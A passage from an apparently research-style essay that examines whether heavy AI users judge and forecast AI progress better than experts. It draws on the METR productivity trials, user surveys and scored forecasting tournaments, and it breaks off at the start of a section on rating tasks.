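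In Karpathy's account, many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025 and have judged AI by it ever since. They share examples of its mistakes, such as videos of its voice mode struggling with whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Others pay for the newest models and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, through programs such as Codex and Claude Code that let a model work as an agent. According to The Decoder, Karpathy thinks these models can now restructure whole codebases or hunt for security holes without help. People who have seen this expect much more from AI than those who have seen a chatbot make silly mistakes.

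Axios' *The three realities of AI* popularised the argument and described three camps: power users who run agents around the clock, doubters who haven't seen what AI can do, and resisters who understand AI and want nothing to do with it. Karpathy, who told a podcast that he spends 16 hours a day giving orders to agents, is plainly a power user. The resisters are a problem for his argument, though, because they seem to understand AI without using it heavily.

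Karpathy also compares heavy users with casual ones rather than with experts, so he could be right even if programmers understand AI no better than experts do. His own record doesn't suggest that heavy use gives much advance warning. In October 2025 he called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, and by late January 2026 he was describing a sudden change in how programmers work. Despite having about as much experience of AI as anybody, he didn't see the change coming three months ahead, though he recognised it soon after it arrived.

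### Newer models and longer practice

Karpathy is right that most people don't see the best models. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million and its paying subscribers at more than 50 million, or about one user in eighteen. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of the service. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, so anyone who judged AI by voice mode in April 2026 was judging a model about two years out of date.

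Access to the newest models gives heavy users only a limited advantage over experts, because a professor can buy the same subscription, which costs about $200 a month at the top level. Some people also get better models than any paying customer. OpenAI first released its model Sol to selected partners, and Anthropic restricts Mythos, the more powerful sibling of its Fable models, to a small number of trusted organisations. If access determined who forecast best, the best forecasters would be the AI companies' own researchers, who are domain experts.

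Experienced AI users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, according to a March 2026 Anthropic report cited by Axios. But practice may not fully explain this. People who got poor results may have given up, which would leave mostly people for whom AI worked well from the start.

Better evidence of skill comes from an experiment on spotting AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. In every batch of 60, half came from American magazines and newspapers and half from a language model given the same headlines and target lengths. Four readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. The other five often used them for editing, copywriting and similar work.

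| First batch of 60 articles | Rarely or never write with AI (4) | Often write with AI (5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they caught | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles they blamed on AI | 51.7% | 4.0% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

The inexperienced readers did about as well as chance, but they were nearly as confident as the frequent users. They suspected any fancy word, while the frequent users knew which particular words AI overused. They also assumed that people write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true. The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or disguised to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Of the automatic detectors the researchers tried, only the commercial product Pangram did as well.

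Nobody told the readers which answers were right, so they must have already had the skill. Still, the researchers picked four of the five frequent users because they resembled the first one, who had scored almost perfectly. All five worked with words for a living, and a good editor might learn to notice the habits of AI writing after fairly little use.

This skill can also go out of date. One of the frequent users caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches. When the researchers switched to o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, the same person caught 5 out of 30, and none once o1-Pro's articles were also disguised. This reader had relied on informal writing as a sign of a human author and, without feedback, couldn't learn that the sign had stopped working. The other four frequent users coped well with the new model. The experiment doesn't directly test the accuracy claim,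 because recognising what AI writes today isn't the same as forecasting what it will do. But it does show that frequent users know real things about AI that other people only think they know.

### Programmers as a guide to everyone else

Karpathy himself gave a reason to be careful about generalising from heavy users. He thinks the recent improvements are concentrated in technical work, and that even people who pay for the best models won't notice a dramatic change when they use them for search, writing or advice. He attributes this partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. A computer can easily and reliably check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily grade an essay. He also says AI companies put more of their staff on technical work because technical customers are worth more to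 them.

If he is right, programmers who extend their own experience to teachers or social workers will expect too much too soon. Their experience should be a better guide to other jobs where a computer can check the results. Bookkeeping is partly like this, because a computer can check whether a ledger balances, but a balanced ledger can still list a holiday as a business expense.

Some heavy users say the same about the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, praises Anthropic's latest model for long, difficult tasks but thinks it isn't appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most household uses. Mollick (2026), in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, had early access to the first Fable model and found it a big leap over its rivals, but admitted that many of its most impressive results would interest only small portions of the newsletter's readers.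 These included a sophisticated social science paper and a ten-page poem about a haircut in which every word began with "s".

One test of the indicator claim is whether everyone else will come to use AI as programmers do. Axios reports that nearly half of American adults use chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people do with them, which implies that people will do more once they learn how. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, suspects that the phrase is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly meet a need. He doubts that AI has changed the lives of people who use it a couple of times a week and can't think what to do with it on an average day.

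Heavy users are a few years ahead if other people just haven't learned what agents can do, but if other people have no use for agents, heavy users are more like the hobbyists who expected a 3D printer in every home. Evans expects OpenAI's advertising business to pay for giving free users the latest models. That would help show which is true, because lack of access could no longer explain why people who use AI to look things up use it differently from programmers.

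### The METR trial

Heavy users' beliefs should be most reliable in programming, which is also where researchers have checked them most carefully. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run from February to June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who helped maintain large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

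Each programmer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they chose their own tools, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They earned $150 an hour and completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accuracy.

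The jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Here is what each group expected or believed, for work that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI | Minutes too low |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 | 43 |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 80 | 39 |
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | 57 |
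| Baseline of "no change" | 100 | 19 |
| Measured result | 119 | |

The programmers came closer than the experts, but this supports the accuracy claim only weakly, because both groups got the direction wrong and the mechanical forecast was more accurate than either. The groups also answered different questions, since the programmers made predictions about their own jobs while the experts predicted an average for strangers from a description of the study. And most of the programmers weren't heavy users of these tools. They typically had tens to hundreds of hours of experience with language models, but only 44% had used Cursor before.

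Small amounts of practice don't seem to have helped. Programmers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The programmers' forecasts of how long individual jobs would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI, so they had a fair idea of which jobs would take longer. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, and doing the work hardly changed their minds.

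One reason programmers misjudge how AI affects their speed may be that they do each job only once. Someone who finishes a repair in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without AI. Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

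Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result might not apply elsewhere. The slowdown was larger on jobs the programmers knew well, and people starting a small project from scratch might have gained a lot even then. The trial also measured the tools of early 2025, which are several generations behind those of December 2026, so the 19% slowdown doesn't show whether AI slows programmers down now. The lasting result is the 39-minute gap between how long the programmers believed their work took and how long it actually took.

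### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, this time paying them $50 an hour. By then, many open-source programmers were using agents. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become unreliable.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
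|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a speed-up, though neither interval rules out no effect. But the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because the coin flip might forbid AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

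Suppose a programmer has ten jobs of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so it would save 27% overall. If the programmer submits only the first six to the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%, even if the experiment is well run.

The experiment had other problems. One programmer didn't finish any of the jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. People who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each job had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited. The lower pay probably also discouraged some people from taking part. METR (2026) concluded that AI had probably sped programmers up by early 2026 and that its estimates were likely to be too low, but that the data were only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

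The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described holding back important or daunting tasks and warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

Programmers' refusal to work without AI is evidence that they value it, but they may value it for reasons other than speed. In the first trial, programmers tended to keep using Cursor even though it had slowed them down. Their choices about which jobs to submit are still somewhat informative. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on jobs where programmers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The data are noisy, so the difference could be chance. If it's real, programmers can tell which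 jobs suit AI, even if they exaggerate how much it helps.

### What users say about their own gains

Because experiments were getting harder to run, METR began asking people about their work instead. In May 2026 it published a survey of 349 technical workers, about half of whom regularly used Claude Code. The median worker reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much useful work, depending on how the question was worded.

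The two can differ widely because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use an agent to build an interactive data display in an hour when it would have taken a week by hand. That looks like an enormous gain in speed, but the researcher wouldn't have spent a week on the display.

The survey also asked workers to forecast how much AI would multiply the value of their work. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5, up from 2 in March 2026 and a retrospective estimate of 1.3 for March 2025. If the figure rose by the same proportion as in the previous year, it would reach about 3.1. These users therefore expected continued improvement, but at a slower rate than they believed they had just experienced.

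That forecast will be hard to score. METR would like to survey the same people again, but their answers in 2027 would also be opinions. If they report 2.5 then, they will have correctly predicted what they would later believe, but not necessarily what AI did for their work.

METR had several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Seven people answered 10 or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been the most willing to reply. Heavier and more experienced users reported larger gains, which may be real or may just reflect the enthusiasm that made them heavy users.

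Records of people's work have a similar weakness. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff held in January 2026 and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had taken. METR treated this as an upper limit on the real gain, because people use AI where they expect it to help and do some things only because AI makes them quick. AI also doesn't speed up meetings, and someone who is 4 times as fast for half the day and no faster for the other half gets 2.5 times as much done. When METR asked some of the staff for their own estimates, all were lower than the language model's, so people who have learned about the problem can apparently correct for it.

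### Counting the gains at Anthropic

Some of the heaviest users of AI work at the companies that make it. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median employee reported a fourfold increase in output. In the second quarter of that year, the company's contributors each added 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July note, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what the increase in code meant for research.

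Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a combination of coding and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that was half, and AI didn't help with the rest of their work, 8 times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83 times the output. The answer stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 under a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other work. But AI may write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by that leaves 4.4 times the code and about 2.1 times the output. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, like a tool that someone at METR made to diagram how a project's tasks depended on each other. Kwa settled on about 2.5, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the method.

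Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which more productive staff don't increase. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. By that formula, the employees' fourfold estimate would mean progress had roughly doubled in speed. In April, Anthropic had judged the speed-up to be well short of a doubling, which suggests the employees' figure was too high at the time.

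METR (2026) had already concluded in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was poor evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the fourfold figure, favours having outsiders question employees who understand exactly what each measure of speed-up means.

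Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks looking for evidence that didn't depend only on what employees said, including test results for unreleased models and records of computing power and staffing. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that on well-defined tasks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. So the employees were right that AI was speeding up their work, but may have been some months early in their estimates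 of how much.

### Comparing one model with another

By late 2026, trials that took AI away from people had become hard to run, so METR tried giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the refusals, because nobody has to work without AI, and the selection of jobs, because everyone has the same one. But it can't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

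On 12 June 2026 a US export order forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, and for about two and a half weeks programmers had to do their ordinary work with older models. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and after the switch. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written summary, the share of their changes that projects accepted hardly moved, and starting to use a coding agent had made much more difference than having the best one. Accepted changes are a crude measure, since a programmer might use a better model to attempt harder things. But the study fits a finding in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) that programmers with AI did up to 180% more coding but released only 30% more software.

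Someone who used Fable 5 every day could have told you correctly that it was a much better programmer than the model it replaced. But using it would have taught them very little about how much time projects spend reviewing and testing changes, or how much of the extra code anyone needed. They would have had to know both to predict that losing the model would barely affect the amount of finished work.

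Even when judging what AI can do, heavy users see a selected set of cases, because they learn to avoid the jobs it does badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. A programmer who has watched an agent rebuild a codebase overnight still has solid evidence that agents can do it, and a scholar who doubts it should defer to the programmer. But months of working with agents won't settle whether they will double a company's output by next year, because the programmer has never seen the same company do the same year's work without them.

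## Scored forecasts of AI progress and adoption

Programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work, but predicting where AI is going is a different task. By late 2026, researchers could compare several sets of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts came from domain experts, superforecasters, AI enthusiasts and members of the public, and covered benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models), company revenue and how widely people would use AI.

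### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the four questions about AI benchmarks.

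| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

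Both groups expected much less progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. It's hard to say how much better the experts did, because better language models lay behind all four results, so they weren't separate surprises. If the results had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a chance of all four happening of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, a 65-fold advantage for the experts. If the four had to happen together or not at all, each group's chance of all four could be no higher than its chance of the Olympiad medal, and the experts' advantage would be less than fourfold.

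Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low, with actual scores near the top of the range they had thought possible. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. Their habit of starting from "no change" probably hurt them.

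The experts may have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields. Domain experts in the tournament also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where it made them less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts who always expect their own technology to advance quickly would be more accurate than superforecasters about AI and less accurate about hydrogen, even if they knew no more about the pace of either.

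Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like ranking third from the bottom in a group of 100 people.

Individual experts and superforecasters didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change". "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH or the Olympiad, so this result comes mostly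 from the other questions.

The tournament doesn't test whether heavy users forecast better, because participants made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside AI research used a language model every day. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so someone who correctly predicts next year's models may deserve no extra trust about the end of the century.

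### AI insiders' forecasts for 2025

The forecasters who most resemble engaged AI users are the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on where AI would be at the end of 2025. The site recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

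| Measure | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Value at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
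| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and much too low only on Cybench. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. The survey's median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 7 points too high. Two of the starting scores changed when OpenAI's o3 model came out, and a "no change" forecast made after that would have missed by 9 points on SWE-Bench Verified. The forecasters barely beat this baseline on SWE-Bench Verified but beat it easily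 on the other benchmarks.

The respondents did worse on questions about the world outside the tests. Their forecast of AI revenue, a rough measure of use because it shows how much people will pay, was only about half the true figure. Part of the problem was the starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But although the respondents were more optimistic about AI's progress than nearly anyone, many expected revenue to grow only two- or threefold in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low.

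They also expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did. The median forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2. Most of the respondents feared AI themselves and may have assumed that other people would soon feel the same way, much as the students with the sandwich boards thought others would choose as they had.

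The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting independently, and 30% for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters' skill, and OpenAI decided the outcomes itself.

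Among these insiders, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on the benchmarks over the next year than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

These results support the accuracy claim only partly. The respondents probably used AI more than most people, since they worked with it or read about it for pleasure, but the published analysis covers their careers and expectations, not their use. The survey also had no group of senior experts answering the same questions. It does show that a crowd of engaged people can forecast test scores a year ahead quite well and still misjudge what the rest of society will do. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which also covers revenue and public opinion. Its results will soon show whether the same errors recur.

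### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project in June 2025. Every month it sends several questions to a panel and offers rewards for accuracy. The first three rounds included 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, many of whom had shown unusual commitment in earlier studies.

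Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. Where they differed, experts usually expected more progress, and the public expected less than either. Forecasts varied little between types of expert. People in the AI industry, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, gave forecasts much like those of economists. People who build AI are likely to use it more than economists do, so if heavy use strongly changed forecasts, the two groups should probably have differed. But nobody measured their use, and staff of the leading companies were less willing to join, making up 18% of the people invited and 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for this barely changed the results.

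Few of the panel's questions have been settled, but AI has already overtaken several of the forecasts.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | Not reported | Not reported | At least 33% |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

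FrontierMath allows a rough comparison between the panel and the AI Digest's respondents. The respondents forecast 40%, while the panel's experts forecast 31%, even though they answered months later, which should have made the task easier. The junior enthusiasts therefore forecast more accurately than some of the most cited scientists in the field. This is about as close as the published evidence comes to testing whether early adopters and heavy users predict better than experts. But it is a single benchmark, and the two groups saw different starting points. After o3, the AI Digest gave a best score of 24%, while the panel saw 19%, from Epoch AI's test of another model. The median expert also gave a one-in-four chance of a score above 41%, so experts did consider the outcome possible.

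The coding forecast proved wrong even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* covers a round that closed on 20 December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the miss was less dramatic than it looks. According to a comment beneath the post, the best four models before that had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different ones between them. Still, AI reached 33% about five years before the median expert expected.

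In the spring 2026 round, forecasters predicted METR's "time horizon", which is the longest software task a model completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two forecasts. AI companies have since released several stronger models, so all three forecasts were probably too low.

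In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters had been the more cautious group in 2022 but were now the least cautious.

In 2025 and again in 2026, panelists rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' larger increase suggests that they learned from the surprises, but nobody can check the new ratings until 2040.

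### How much people will use AI

On adoption, experts and the public disagreed most clearly about work. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of all US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. A quarter of experts predicted 9% or less, and another quarter predicted at least 30%. The measure comes from a survey that asks workers how much they use AI. Its estimate for November 2024 was 4.1%, but the forecasters saw an earlier estimate of 2%, so their predictions may be too low.

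A later round of the same survey put the share at 5.7% in August 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A straight line through the two readings would reach about 17% at the end of 2030, close to the experts' forecast. The public's forecast would be right only if growth slowed to well under half that rate. The two readings are only nine months apart, and self-reported hours are imprecise, but the trend makes the experts' number look more like an extrapolation than a bold prediction. Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026. If they had its help for half their working hours, they alone would account for about 8% of all hours, which also fits that trend.

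The median expert also predicted that 15% of US adults would use AI for companionship every day by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and that driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, explained his own forecast for driverless cars in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed that their share of trips, which was 0.27% at the end of 2024, would double every year, reaching about 2.2% in 2027 and 17% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027.

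Mayland thinks experts tend to assume that AI will be adopted as fast as the research advances. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. His own forecast stayed with the trend, and it can be checked against the 2027 results. Superforecasters don't always expect slower adoption than experts do. They predicted that drugs discovered with AI would make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts predicted 25% and the public 15%.

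### The Millennium Prize question

The panel's most striking miss was about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 of when AI would solve one of the remaining six or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

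About a year later, on 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, sometimes "blow up", meaning that the predicted speeds become infinite. In November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

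That doesn't settle the panel's question, because the answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI help. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and described its process for judging solutions as deliberately unhurried. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it still referred to "claims" about Navier–Stokes.

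Mayland anticipated this problem. The Clay Institute awards a prize only after a solution has appeared in a recognised publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. He reasoned that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, and gave that a 2% chance. Navier–Stokes can't count before September 2028 if the organisers require the prize conditions, but it could count within months if they accept a clear statement from the institute that the problem is solved.

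| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Penalty if the answer is "no" | Penalty if the answer is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (median expert) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 2% (Mayland) | 0.0004 | 0.96 |

Mayland's 2% could therefore earn an almost perfect score even in a year when AI has solved the problem. That score would fairly reward him for reading the rules, but it would be misleading about how well he predicted AI. His 2030 forecast is more revealing because the waiting period should be over by then. He gave 40%, about twice the median for experts and for superforecasters.

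Some other people gave low forecasts because they doubted that current AI could have the deep new ideas such problems need. One expert wrote that it could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics of this kind. Their forecasts might score as well as Mayland's, but their reason turned out to be wrong. The panel also collects written explanations, which matter because a forecast alone doesn't show whether someone understood the rules well or misjudged the technology.

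Two public statements from 2025 show how far experts can disagree. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. In June the Clay Institute's president said AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to them. Hassabis was about right on the timing, although OpenAI was the first to do it. The panelists who gave high forecasts often cited him, while those who gave low ones tended to ignore him or dismiss such statements as company publicity. Hassabis was building AI and had access to unpublished work that chatbot subscribers don't see, so his success isn't evidence that heavy users forecast well. It also doesn't show that company leaders are reliable in general, since they have an interest in predicting fast progress.

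### Scoring forecasters by their use of AI

No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of people's AI forecasts by how much they use AI, which would test whether heavy users predict better. The 2022 tournament grouped people by expertise and forecasting record, the AI Digest's analysis grouped them by how soon they expected human-level machines, and the expert panel grouped them by profession. The panel does not separate members who run coding agents all day from those who have never opened a chatbot, either in its public group or among its experts.

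Researchers could easily ask panelists how many hours a week they use AI and what for, then check whether the heavy users' existing forecasts were more accurate. They would need to compare people with similar knowledge and include questions where predictions of slow progress could turn out to be right, because AI has recently exceeded most forecasts of its abilities.

AI's own forecasting ability will soon make heavy users' scores harder to interpret. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with a company that builds forecasting AI, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but his *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says that they are now close. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What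 Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that superforecasters still lead the overall ranking, and that the questions settled so far favour AI because they are short-range and rich in data. Either way, a heavy user who scores well in 2027 may have learned something from working with AI every day, or may have asked it for the answer.

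## What AI is used for: expert ratings and users' behaviour

The accuracy claim is hard to test while nobody scores heavy AI users' forecasts separately. The indicator claim is easier to test because AI use leaves records. Researchers can compare those records with the work experts thought AI could do, and check whether later users do the same things as earlier ones.

### Rating tasks

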